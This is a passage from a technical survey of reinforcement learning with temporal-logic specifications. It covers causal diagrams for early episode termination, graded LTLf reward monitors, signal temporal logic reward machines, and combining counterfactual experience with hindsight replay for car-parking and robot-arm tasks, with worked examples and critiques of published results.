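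The 2025 paper also uses diagrams to check whether a team's task can be split between agents that train separately. In its main example, one agent must close a leaking pipe (P) and unlock a door (D), and another must then go through the door and power a generator (G). Powering the generator before the pipe is closed ruins the task, so the team would fail on the sequence D, G, P, even though both agents would succeed if judged separately. A one-way ramp makes this sequence impossible, because the first agent cannot return to the pipe after unlocking the door. With a formula for the ramp added, the check confirms that the split is valid. In 50 runs, training the agents separately took about a tenth as many steps as training a single controller for both.

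### What "causal" means here

The walls, the door and the flower pot cause the agent to miss the office, and soda is merely located behind them. The arrow from s to G ¬o wrongly suggests that soda is the cause. The formula G(s → G ¬o) expresses the regularity that no attainable trace contains soda and later the office. If a bell rang whenever the agent picked up soda, "bell → G ¬o" would be equally correct, although disconnecting the bell would not open a way to the office.

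In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a causal model also predicts what would happen if someone intervened, for instance by moving the soda to the other side of the door. A temporal-logic diagram makes no such prediction, and nothing in it indicates whether it would still be true after the change.

The direction of an arrow also has little causal meaning. Paliwal and colleagues require the cause's truth value to be determined no later than the effect's, which excludes an arrow such as X p → q. But p → q and ¬q → ¬p are logically equivalent and both meet this requirement, so the same knowledge can be represented with p as the cause in one diagram and ¬q as the cause in another.

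A strong enough regularity is sufficient for ending episodes early. A pattern in recorded data may exist only because of how the agent behaved. A diagram that holds is true whatever actions the agent chooses, so it remains valid as the agent's policy changes during training. A diagram can fail only if the environment changes or its author made a mistake. The road-crossing diagram is weaker in this respect because it includes the condition that the agent crosses exactly when the light is on, which describes the agent's behaviour.

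*Inferring Causal Graph Temporal Logic Formulas to Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2026) comes closer to Pearl's sense. Its formulas have the form do(φ) ⇝ ψ, where "do" means forcing the variables to values that make φ true, overriding what would normally happen. The algorithm scores a proposed cause by how clearly the effect occurs when it enforces the cause (sufficiency) and how clearly the effect fails when it prevents the cause (necessity). It then adjusts the formula to improve these scores. On simulated gene and power networks, agents using this method learned faster than plain Q-learning. The method needs a simulator in which it can force variables to chosen values, whereas someone who knows the map can draw a diagram for the coffee-or-soda grid without a simulator.

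### A false diagram

All the guarantees assume that the diagram is true, and a small slip can easily break this assumption. In the earlier coffee corridor, the formula G(c → N ¬o) is true. It means that the agent is never in the office one step after getting coffee. Replacing N with G gives G(c → G ¬o), which means that the agent never reaches the office after getting coffee. This formula is false, and it rules out the only sequence that earns a reward.

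Here the error is easy to detect by checking the value of the starting state before training. No permitted sequence earns anything, so the starting state has the value 0 in both B₁ and B₂, and the episode ends before the agent can move.

The same kind of error can also stay hidden. Suppose someone removes the flower pot from the coffee-or-soda grid, so the agent can carry soda to the office, and the coffee machine breaks, so the agent can no longer get coffee. Nobody updates the diagram. The agent can now earn a reward only by delivering soda, which is worth 1. But the reward machine still includes coffee, so value iteration gives the starting state the same value as before, 0.82. The episode ends with 0 whenever the agent reaches the soda, so the Q-table stays at zero however long training lasts.

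More experience cannot correct this mistake. A trace that begins with soda and ends in the office would show that the diagram is wrong, but the agent never completes one because the algorithm ends any episode that begins with soda at that point. If the coffee machine still worked, the error would be harder to notice, because the agent would learn to deliver coffee for an average of 0.91 and never discover that soda earned 1.

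This matters because Corazza and colleagues want to reuse reward machines in new environments. The reward machine can move to another building unchanged, but the diagram describes the old building and needs checking. One safeguard would be to let a small share of episodes continue instead of ending early. If the agent then carried soda into the office, the causal automaton would enter its "impossible" state, which cannot happen if the diagram is correct.

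Some newer methods, including *Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), infer the causal formula from experience. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this for environments that change permanently after a hidden sequence of events. In its main test, a patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and tend to improve afterwards. The agent starts with an automaton in which the change never happens. Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, a solver builds the smallest one that fits all the contradicting episodes so far.

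In both test environments, this method found the correct automaton and performed as well as an agent that knew it from the start. A person must name events that can occur only before the change or only after it, such as a rise in symptoms. The convergence proof assumes that, for every wrong automaton, the agent can reach an episode that exposes the error. A false diagram that ends episodes early can prevent the agent from reaching those episodes.

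## Balancing a pole: formulas that are partly true

The labels in the previous cases are either true or false, which works better for the coffee example than for balancing a pole. If "balanced" means within 12 degrees of upright, a pole leaning by one degree gets the same label as a pole about to fall. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces such labels with numbers between 0 and 1 and bases the reward on how close a formula is to being true. The agent then gets feedback long before it completes a task, but the feedback can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

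### Truth values between 0 and 1

The logic keeps the operators of LTLf and changes only the truth conditions. Write v(φ, i) for the value of φ at position i of a trace:

- v(a, i) is the number that the labelling function assigns to fact a at position i
- v(¬φ, i) = 1 − v(φ, i)
- v(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, i) is the smaller of v(φ₁, i) and v(φ₂, i)
- v(X φ, i) = v(φ, i+1), or 0 at the last position
- v(F φ, i) is the largest value of φ from position i to the last
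- v(G φ, i) is the smallest value of φ from position i to the last

For each position j from i onwards, there is a minimum over the value of φ₂ at j and the values of φ₁ at every position from i up to j − 1. The value of φ₁ U φ₂ at i is the largest of these minima.

If every label is 0 or 1, these rules agree with ordinary LTLf. With other labels, some LTLf equivalences fail. For example, c ∨ ¬c is always true in LTLf, but its graded value is 0.5 when c is 0.5.

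In the five-cell corridor, let c measure closeness to the coffee, so that it is 1 in cell 0 and falls by 0.25 per cell. Let o measure closeness to the office in the same way, from 0 in cell 0 to 1 in cell 4. The best plan for the errand F(c ∧ F o) then gives these values:

| Step | Cell entered | c | o | Best c so far | Value of F(c ∧ F o) so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
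| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each position so far gives the smaller of two numbers, c at that position and the highest o from there onwards. The value after step 4 is the largest of these results. Position 2 gives the smaller of 1 and 0.5, and no other position gives more, so the value is 0.5.

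The Boolean formula would be false for five steps and then true, whereas the graded value starts to rise at step 4. It does not rise when the agent reaches the coffee, because a minimum depends only on the weaker part, which at that point is the office. If the agent walks to the office first and then to the coffee, the value after six steps is 0.5.

### Registers instead of automaton states

A graded formula can take many values, so a small automaton cannot record them all. Adalat and Belardinelli's *quantitative reward monitor* stores numbers in registers, with at least one for each part of the formula. The register for F φ keeps the largest value of φ so far, and the register for G φ keeps the smallest. After every step, the agent receives the value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight.

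The monitor also has states, but its transitions do not depend on the labels. The monitor for each part of a formula is a short chain of states that ends in a loop of one or two states. The chains advance together, so the number of states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, whereas a DFA can need doubly exponentially many. This count leaves out the contents of the registers, which hold the memory that a DFA keeps in its states. For example, two registers with ten possible values each can hold 100 combinations of values.

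The construction also fails on ordered tasks. For F(c ∧ F o), it keeps the largest value of o so far, takes the minimum of that and the current c, and keeps the largest result. But the formula requires the agent to reach the office at the same time as the coffee or later. On the best plan in the table, these registers end at 0.5 instead of 1. If the agent visits the office first and the coffee second, they end at 1 instead of 0.5, so the monitor would reward doing the errand in the wrong order.

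Adalat and Belardinelli's illustration, ¬a U (a ∧ F b), has the same fault, because its published register updates combine the current a with the best b so far. Their correctness theorem, which equates the reward register with the formula's value, therefore fails for such formulas. To fix the coffee errand, the monitor should keep the best c so far, take the minimum of that and the current o after each step, and keep the largest of these minimums. This is a graded version of the past-looking formula "the office now, and coffee at some point up to now".

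The experiments test formulas that can be partly true, but none of these formulas requires one event to follow another, so the experiments could not reveal this fault.

### The cart and the pole

In Cartpole, a standard control task, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Adalat and Belardinelli add a target position, 2, and use two formulas with weights:

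- F G reach_goal, with weight 2
- G balanced, with weight 4

The label "balanced" is (0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209 while the pole is within 0.209 radians (12 degrees) of upright, and 0 otherwise. The label "reach_goal" is the position divided by 2, or 0 if the position is at most 0.01.

On a finite trace, F G φ depends only on the last position, so the first formula contributes twice the current value of reach_goal. The second contributes four times the *lowest* value of balanced so far. Here is an invented trace, with much larger movements than a real cart makes in one step:

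| Step | Position | Angle | reach_goal | balanced | Lowest balanced so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | ζ |

At step 4 the pole is almost upright again, but the reward for balance does not recover, because "always" keeps the worst value.

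With Boolean labels, the agent would receive a reward of 4 at every step until the pole falls, and another 2 whenever the cart is within 0.1 of the target. The Boolean reward for balance is therefore dense. The graded version mainly adds a steady incentive to move towards the target.

The symbol ζ at step 5 is a fixed number that is zero or negative. The monitor classifies G balanced as a safety formula because it contains no "until" or "eventually". Once the value of a safety formula falls to 0, the agent receives ζ at every later step, regardless of the values of the other formulas. Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light and should not be able to make up for it later. In Cartpole the rule hardly matters, because the episode ends when the pole falls. It matters more in Conveyor Belt, a grid world where the agent should save a vase and the episode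 continues after the vase breaks.

A graded safety formula can be almost broken for a long time without triggering this rule, since a value of 0.01 is still above 0. The rule can also trigger too early. For Bipedal Walker, a simulated walking robot, the specification includes G smooth, where "smooth" measures how close the robot's speed is to a target speed. This label is 0 when the robot stands still, and the robot starts almost at rest, so the formula as printed would cancel all reward from the start.

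### Twelve environments

Adalat and Belardinelli compared three rewards in 12 test environments: the original reward, a Boolean monitor and a graded monitor. For Cartpole, they had added the target position to the original reward. In six small grid worlds, they used tabular Q-learning, with 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each. In six physical simulations, they used PPO, with ten runs of 500,000 steps each (a million for Pendulum).

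The three rewards have different scales, so the comparison uses a separate *task completion* score that the agent never receives. In Cartpole, this score is the average of reach_goal and balanced at the end of an episode. The figures below are averages over all training episodes, so they reflect how quickly the agent learned as well as how good its final policy was.

| Environment | Original reward (%) | Boolean monitor (%) | Graded monitor (%) |
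|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Cartpole | 44.67 | 30.92 | 33.34 |
| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.78 | 7.43 | 14.43 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.33 | 84.38 | 84.95 |
| Taxi | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Island Navigation | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 |
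| Sokoban | 50.23 | 52.00 | 53.15 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |

The graded monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in 11 environments, while the original reward was best in nine. In Frozen Lake, the Boolean monitor led the graded one by 3.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals of only ±0.1. This contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's conclusion that the graded monitor "consistently matches or outperforms" the Boolean one and should always do at least as well.

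In Frozen Lake, the two monitors should have produced the same rewards, because the appendix to Adalat and Belardinelli's extended version (2025) lists the same formulas, weights and true-or-false labels for both. Something other than graded truth must have caused the gap, perhaps the extra states that each monitor adds to the Q-table. Gaps of 3 points or less, as in Cartpole, Lunar Lander, Conveyor Belt and Sokoban, are therefore weak evidence for graded truth.

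The larger gaps also have other possible explanations:

- **Acrobot.** The agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a given height. The graded monitor adds a reward for speed and raises the weight for height from 10 to 50, so the labels are not the only difference. Lack of feedback cannot fully explain the Boolean monitor's failure either. The original reward is −1 per step until success, which gives no more guidance, yet it led to 99.07%.
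- **Pendulum.** The formulas and weights are the same, but the Boolean labels require the cosine of the angle to be exactly 1 and the speed to be exactly 1. A real-valued measurement almost never meets such a condition. A small tolerance, as in Cartpole, would have made the comparison fairer.
- **Taxi.** The two monitors use different formulas. The Boolean version penalises "always dropping off without a passenger", which becomes false as soon as the taxi does anything else. The graded version uses F G, so it penalises each illegal drop-off.
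- **Mountain Car.** A car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The score measures its position, and a car parked at the bottom scores about 40%. All three rewards gave about that score, so none of them led to much success.

In Pendulum, a formula with graded labels can still come close to a carefully designed reward. In the small grids, Adalat and Belardinelli often used Boolean labels for both monitors, because straight-line distance ignores obstacles and can lead the agent into dead ends.

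The results for learning speed are also mixed. The graded monitor's rewards took fewer episodes to stabilise in Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake and Taxi, but more in Island Navigation, Conveyor Belt and Sokoban. Rewards can stabilise even when the agent has learned a poor policy, so faster stabilisation is not necessarily better.

In Frozen Lake, the printed weight of −10 on G ¬reach_hole would penalise the agent for staying out of the lake, although the text says that it penalises falling in. The formula is true as long as the agent has not fallen in, so the agent would lose 10 points for every safe step. The code may differ from the printed version. The error cannot explain the gap between the monitors, because both share it.

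### When a near miss earns more than success

Potential-based shaping adds differences in potential that cancel out over an episode. A graded monitor instead rewards the agent with the current value at every step, and these rewards accumulate. They can change which policy is best even when the monitor computes every value correctly.

Suppose the corridor agent receives the correct value of F(c ∧ F o) after each step, with γ = 0.9. If the episode ends on delivery, the six-step errand has a return of 2.12. The agent can get a return of 6.78 without ever getting the coffee. It steps left into cell 1, where c is 0.75, then walks right to cell 3, where o is 0.75. After that it moves between cells 3 and 4 forever and receives 0.75 at every step.

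If the episode continues after delivery, with a reward of 1 at every later step, the best policy does deliver the coffee, but it takes ten steps because the agent makes the same near miss first. Its return is 7.74, compared with 7.44 for the direct route. Receiving 0.75 from the third step more than makes up for receiving 1 four steps later. A Boolean reward would make the direct route best in both cases.

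Acrobot has the same risk. Its episode ends when the tip of the pendulum reaches the goal height, and the register for F reach_goal stores the greatest height so far. After an agent reaches 90% of the goal height, this formula gives it a reward of 45 at every later step until it succeeds and the rewards stop.

Graded values are safer as potentials. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sparse reward for satisfying an LTL formula and adds shaping based on how close a robot is to its next subgoal and to anything it must avoid. It sets the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends, so the shaping doesn't change the best policy, even if the measure of closeness is crude. For "holding the cube", the distance between the gripper and the cube is good enough.

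In the hardest environment, where a robot arm moves coloured cubes, shaping raised success rates from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%. With two drones, success rates reached 84.4% to 96.2% with shaping, while agents without it were still far from their final performance. A four-legged robot and a grid-world agent gained little or nothing from shaping, probably because they could already find their goals by exploring.

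Cloete and colleagues also found that using the minimum for "and" works poorly when one part has to come first. If the arm must hold a cube and be at a target position, the minimum draws the gripper towards a point between the cube and the target. The corridor has the same problem, since c ∧ o is highest in cell 2, where the agent starts. To solve this, they mark facts that tend to stay true, such as holding an object, and guide the agent towards those first.

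### What the agent has to remember

Adalat and Belardinelli also state that a memoryless policy is sufficient once the agent observes the product of the environment and the monitor. But their product pairs the environment's state with the monitor's state and leaves out the register values.

Adalat and Belardinelli adapt the equivalence proof of Brafman and colleagues, in which the automaton's state determines the reward. A graded monitor's state does not determine the reward, because the monitor's transitions do not depend on the labels. In Cartpole, two agents can have the same position, speed, angle and monitor state but receive different rewards because only one of their poles wobbled earlier. The reward is therefore not Markovian over the product, and the proof fails.

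The missing values can also affect which action is best. In the version of the corridor where the episode continues after delivery, the best ten-step route goes left from cell 2 after four steps and right from cell 2 after eight. The monitor is already in its loop of one or two states by the first of these moves, and the moves are four steps apart, so it is in the same state both times. A memoryless policy over the product therefore cannot choose left the first time and right the second.

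Adding the registers to the product makes the theorem hold again. In the corridor, the agent needs its cell, the best c so far and the highest value so far. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a more general approach. It defines optimal policies over complete histories, which become Markovian when the history is added to the state. Registers are much smaller than a history, but they can hold any real number, so a Q-table would need to round their values.

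The omission probably did little harm in the 12 environments. Many of their formulas have the form F G φ, which depends only on the latest label, and none depends on the order of events.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is an older way to grade formulas. Its basic facts are inequalities about measured quantities, such as x > 0.5, and its temporal operators can have time limits. For example, F[0,30] φ means that φ becomes true within the next 30 time units.

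*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) describes *robustness*, the usual measure of truth in STL. The formula x > 0.5 has robustness x − 0.5, which is 0.2 at x = 0.7 and −0.1 at x = 0.4. "Not" reverses the sign, while "and", "eventually" and "always" use minima and maxima as before. A positive score means the formula is true and a negative score means it is false, whereas the scale from 0 to 1 has no such dividing line.

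Even so, the policy with the highest average robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) treats these as two separate problems, and *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how their solutions can differ. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula in 80% of episodes with a score of 1 and fails in the rest with scores just below 0. Another always satisfies it with a score of 0.5. The first policy has the higher average, at almost 0.8.

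In practice, robustness can still be the better training signal. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared both objectives in two simulated navigation tasks. Agents that maximised robustness had higher robustness and also satisfied the formula more often. An objective with a slightly wrong optimum can produce better policies if it is much easier to learn from.

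### Reward machines with STL

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas to trigger the transitions of a reward machine. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. On the largest grid, agents with the machine averaged 0.98 out of 1, while plain PPO averaged 0.20. On the 7 × 7 grid, both scored 0.97. The machine gave the agent memory and a reward for the key, so we can learn little about graded truth from this result.

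In this version of Cartpole, the cart must visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The agent receives 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step, for a total of about 800, although completing the task earns about 3,000. The intended policy was still the best one, but the intermediate reward made it harder to find.

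Gómez Ruiz and colleagues solved this with a formula that describes being stuck:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

The formula is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. Ending the episode when the formula becomes true makes staying on the left less rewarding. With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds the machine from the STL formula itself. It aims to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula rather than average robustness, because an agent that maximises the average might score very well in a few episodes and often fail in the others. The machine can track several obligations at once, each with its own clock. If the cart must return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target, each visit starts a new clock. The list of clocks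 and automaton states becomes part of the agent's state, which makes the rewards Markovian. Any policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The list could grow without limit, so they cap it at 50 entries. If it is full, the agent permanently loses the reward for any new entry.

They tested the method on Cartpole and four robot simulations. The easier task, F(a₁ ∧ F a₂) with a safety condition, was to reach a region on one side and then a region on the other, without ever going too far either way. The harder task also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to a target. The comparison agents received robustness as their reward and had either a recurrent network or a window of the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements.

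On the easier task, agents with the machine quickly reached a 100% success rate. They beat the comparison agents in every environment except Fetch, a robot-arm environment, where the results were competitive. On the harder task, the comparison agents did much worse, while agents with the machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal success rates. The two groups differed in both memory and reward, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

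Bozkurt and colleagues normally make the machine's transitions gradual near the boundary of a region, so the agent earns more when it is safely inside. To isolate the effect of this graded truth, they also trained agents with a version that treats every condition as simply true or false. Success rates were about the same, but the gradual version usually led to higher robustness, so once the agent had the right memory, graded truth mostly affected how comfortably it satisfied the formula.

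## Parking a car: conditions on real numbers and learning from failed attempts

An LTLf formula can require "at A" to come before "at B", but it doesn't define where A is. If a car's position is a pair of real numbers, the handwritten labelling function has to check whether the car is within some tolerance of A or B, and perhaps check its angle in a parking bay. Olivieri and colleagues move these conditions from the code into the formula. They also address the problem that a car driving at random almost never ends up parked.

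### Arithmetic inside the formula

Olivieri and colleagues begin with a warehouse robot that has to find a particular box. It has found the box when

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

Here (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the box's location and i is the box's ID. In LTLf, one letter would stand for this whole condition, and handwritten code would have to compute the distance, read the ID and look up the weight. A task with a different box or weight limit might need new code.

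Geatti, Gianola and Gigante introduced linear temporal logic modulo theories over finite traces (LTLfMT) in 2022. It keeps the temporal operators of LTLf but allows such conditions in place of single letters. A "theory" fixes what the symbols in a condition mean. In the theory of real arithmetic, for example, + and < have their usual meanings for real numbers. Other theories cover integers, lists or databases, and one formula can combine several.

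For a car that must reach A, then B, and stay within bounds, the formula is

G(x_min ≤ x ∧ x ≤ x_max) ∧ F((x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² < r_A² ∧ F((x − x_B)² + (y − y_B)² < r_B²))

At every step, a program called an SMT solver works out which conditions are true. Suppose A is at (−0.2, −0.08) with a radius of 0.03, and the car is at (−0.19, −0.06). The left side of the condition for A is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005. This is less than 0.03² = 0.0009, so the car is at A.

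The user supplies only the formula, as a line of text, and values for its constants. To move the target, the user changes two numbers. This is mostly a convenience, because any programming language can evaluate these inequalities once the coordinates are known. A solver is more useful for conditions that contain "for all" or "there exists", which are harder to program by hand.

### Why variables cannot look ahead

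Full LTLfMT can also refer to a variable's value at the next step, written here as x′. For example, the formula G(x′ = x + 1 ∨ x′ = x − 1) requires x to go up or down by one at each step. With conditions like these, a formula can describe the complete run of a program that uses counters. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops, so none can decide for every formula whether some trace satisfies it. The best available procedure finds a satisfying trace if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't.

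Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove this "lookahead" on variables and keep the ordinary temporal operators. Each condition then concerns a single moment, so the solver doesn't have to handle time. They argue that rewards do not need lookahead, since a condition should only capture what the agent can observe now. Even without lookahead, the user can limit how far the car may move in one step by storing its previous position as an extra variable.

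The rest of the translation is the standard one. Replacing the three conditions in the car's formula by letters gives G α₁ ∧ F(α₂ ∧ F α₃), an ordinary LTLf formula, and existing software turns it into a DFA. If the circles around A and B do not overlap, the car can encounter only four automaton states:

| Automaton state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | the car is at A, within bounds | A reached |
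| A reached | the car is at B, within bounds | finished |
| any state | the car is out of bounds | failed |

The solver acts as the labelling function, and the agent learns on the product of the car's state and the automaton's state. The reward is as sparse as it is for any other formula.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

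In hindsight experience replay (HER), the neural network receives both the state and a goal as input. After each episode, the agent stores every step with the original goal and again with a goal that the episode reached, recomputing the reward for the new goal. If a car aims for (0.2, 0.08) and stops at (0.05, 0.02), it receives no reward for the original goal, but the same drive is a success when the goal is (0.05, 0.02). As the network learns to reach many different places, it also gets better at reaching places it has never been. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy because the agent chose its actions while pursuing the original goal.

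In a simple test of learning from failed attempts, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, so a plain agent will practically never see any reward except −1. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 bits, and DQN with HER for up to 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a distant target, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG solved none of these tasks alone but solved all three almost perfectly with HER. For the lifting task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. HER helped even when the target was the same in every episode, as it is for a car with an assigned bay. Learning was faster when the targets varied. Rewards based on distance to the target failed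 on all three tasks, with or without HER. Some agents learned not to touch the box, since pushing it the wrong way reduced their reward.

HER resembles counterfactual experience (CRM) because both keep the real movement and recompute the reward. But CRM goes through every machine state regardless of the outcome, while HER picks the new goal after seeing the outcome. Picking the goal this way can bias the values when outcomes are random. Suppose braking on ice stops the car at one of two places with equal probability. If the agent relabels each attempt with the place it reached, braking appears to succeed every time for both places, though it reaches each only half the time. The attempts stored with their original goals only partly correct this bias.

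### Many stages or a hidden target

CRM helps when rewards are rare because the task has many stages but, as in the HalfCheetah chain task, it adds no rewards until the agent reaches the final target. HER helps when rewards are rare because the final target is hard to find, since it turns any place the car reaches into a target.

To apply HER to a formula, Olivieri and colleagues define a goal as a state of the product MDP. In the example, the true goal is to be at B when the automaton is in "A reached". After a failed episode, HER replaces that goal with the last product state the car was in.

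Suppose the car misses A and stops at some place P. Used alone, HER stores this as a success for the goal "at P, with A still to visit". The network learns something about driving from this, but only for the first stage of the task. With the combined method, CRM first copies the whole episode as if the car had already visited A. HER then relabels the copy as a success for "at P, after visiting A", which is the same stage as the true goal. The agent makes a copy for each automaton state and relabels every copy, so with a three-state automaton it gets about six episodes from one drive.

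Relabelling works better when the goal is to reach a place than when the car must obey a rule. If the car leaves the bounds, its last product state contains "failed", and HER stores the drive as a successful attempt to reach that state. This may not harm the policy for the true goal, but it uses some of the training on a goal nobody wants. The formula with bounds is only an illustration, and none of the tasks in the experiments includes such a rule.

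### Four parking tasks and three for a robot arm

In the parking experiments, the agent controls the throttle and steering of a simulated car in an empty car park. Olivieri and colleagues compared plain DDPG on the product with DDPG using CRM, HER, or both. They ran each method 20 times on each task and measured how often the car completed the task within the time limit. In the table, A, B and G are circles with a radius of 0.03.

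| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| A, then G | CRM alone matched the best methods |
| A and B in either order, then G | CRM alone matched the best methods, and HER alone also did well |
| A, then park in a given bay | methods with HER did better than CRM alone, and plain DDPG failed |
| A and B in either order, then park | only CRM with HER learned the task |

The condition for being parked is

|x − 0.18| + 0.2|y − 0.14| + 0.02|α| + 0.02|β − 1| < 0.0144

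where α and β are the sine and cosine of the car's angle. In a perfect position, the car may be turned about 33 degrees away from the correct direction. Any error in position leaves less room for error in the angle. A car at a random place with a random angle would meet this condition about a twentieth as often as it would be inside one of the circles.

These results fit the different roles of the two methods. CRM handled an added checkpoint well but had trouble when a bay replaced the circle, and the hardest task, which had both changes, required both methods. The researchers' analysis is inconsistent about HER alone, since they list the hardest task among those where HER did well but then report that only the combination learned it. For this task, they also extended the episodes from 200 to 300 steps and used larger training batches so that the algorithms could learn something useful.

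The second environment, Reacher, is a two-jointed arm that moves in a plane. In the easiest task, the hand must move to the far left and then to within 0.01 of a target. A harder version adds a visit to the arm's base, and the hardest also halves the tolerance, which cuts the target's area to a quarter. No method was best on every task, but the combination did about as well as the others or better, and learned faster on the first two tasks.

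The experiments leave out two obvious competitors. One is a hierarchical method such as HRM, which rewards each stage separately and did best in the HalfCheetah task with a chain of points. The other is a better version of HER. Olivieri and colleagues relabel each episode only with its last state, but Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by relabelling each step with several later states from the same episode. Only this version solved the sliding task almost perfectly. HER alone might have done better on parking with this change.

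### Learning what the labels mean

A solver can evaluate x < 0.2 only if it is given the value of x. If the agent has only camera images, it must first learn which images correspond to "coffee" or "office". *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) trains a network to do this using only the rewards and the task's automaton.

The network assigns each image a probability for every symbol, and the automaton uses these to compute the probability of being in each of its states. Suppose the agent in the coffee errand sees an image that the network gives a 70% probability of being the coffee, then one that it gives a 90% probability of being the office. The automaton is in "finished" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the model predicts a reward with that probability. Training raises both estimates if the reward arrives and lowers them if it doesn't.

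Rewards don't always determine the labels. In one of Umili and colleagues' tasks, the agent must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. The network could swap the three names in any way and still predict every reward correctly, so six ways of assigning the names fit the rewards equally well. A wrong assignment that fits the rewards, called a "reasoning shortcut", is harmless until someone reuses the labels in another formula. If the network has swapped lava and the door, an agent told to avoid lava would then avoid the door instead.

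In 2025, Dewidar and Umili removed the assumption that the automaton is known. Their model starts with adjustable probabilities for the automaton's transitions and rewards, and a "temperature" setting pushes these towards definite values. It made little difference whether they allowed 5 or 30 automaton states, or whether the agent saw images or coordinates. However, an agent that rarely receives a reward or a penalty has little evidence to learn labels from.

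Training on many tasks at once can supply more evidence. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent different formulas and trains one labelling network on all of them. The agent receives 1 when it satisfies a formula, −1 when it can no longer do so, and 0 otherwise. Using several formulas can also rule out shortcuts, because the same labels have to fit the rewards for all of them. For example, if one task is to visit the pickaxe before the door, swapping those two labels no longer fits the rewards.

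Pannacci and colleagues tested this on a grid world and a continuous navigation task, both with images. The agents did nearly as well as agents given the correct labels, even on formulas not used in training. The method still needs the list of symbols and the formula for each task, and it assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Even a handwritten condition depends on measurements. If the car is 0.031 from A but its sensor reads 0.029, the solver reports that the car is at A, without indicating any uncertainty. Andrychowicz and colleagues had this problem when they moved their lifting policy to a physical robot, which estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

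When events are rare, good sensors can still produce many false alarms. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. Coffee is in 2 of the 108 cells of the office world. If the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has really found coffee is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

The probabilities that their agent keeps for the reward machine's states are then about 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "no coffee".

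A simpler approach is to count an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. With sensors whose detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent could not learn a reward machine.

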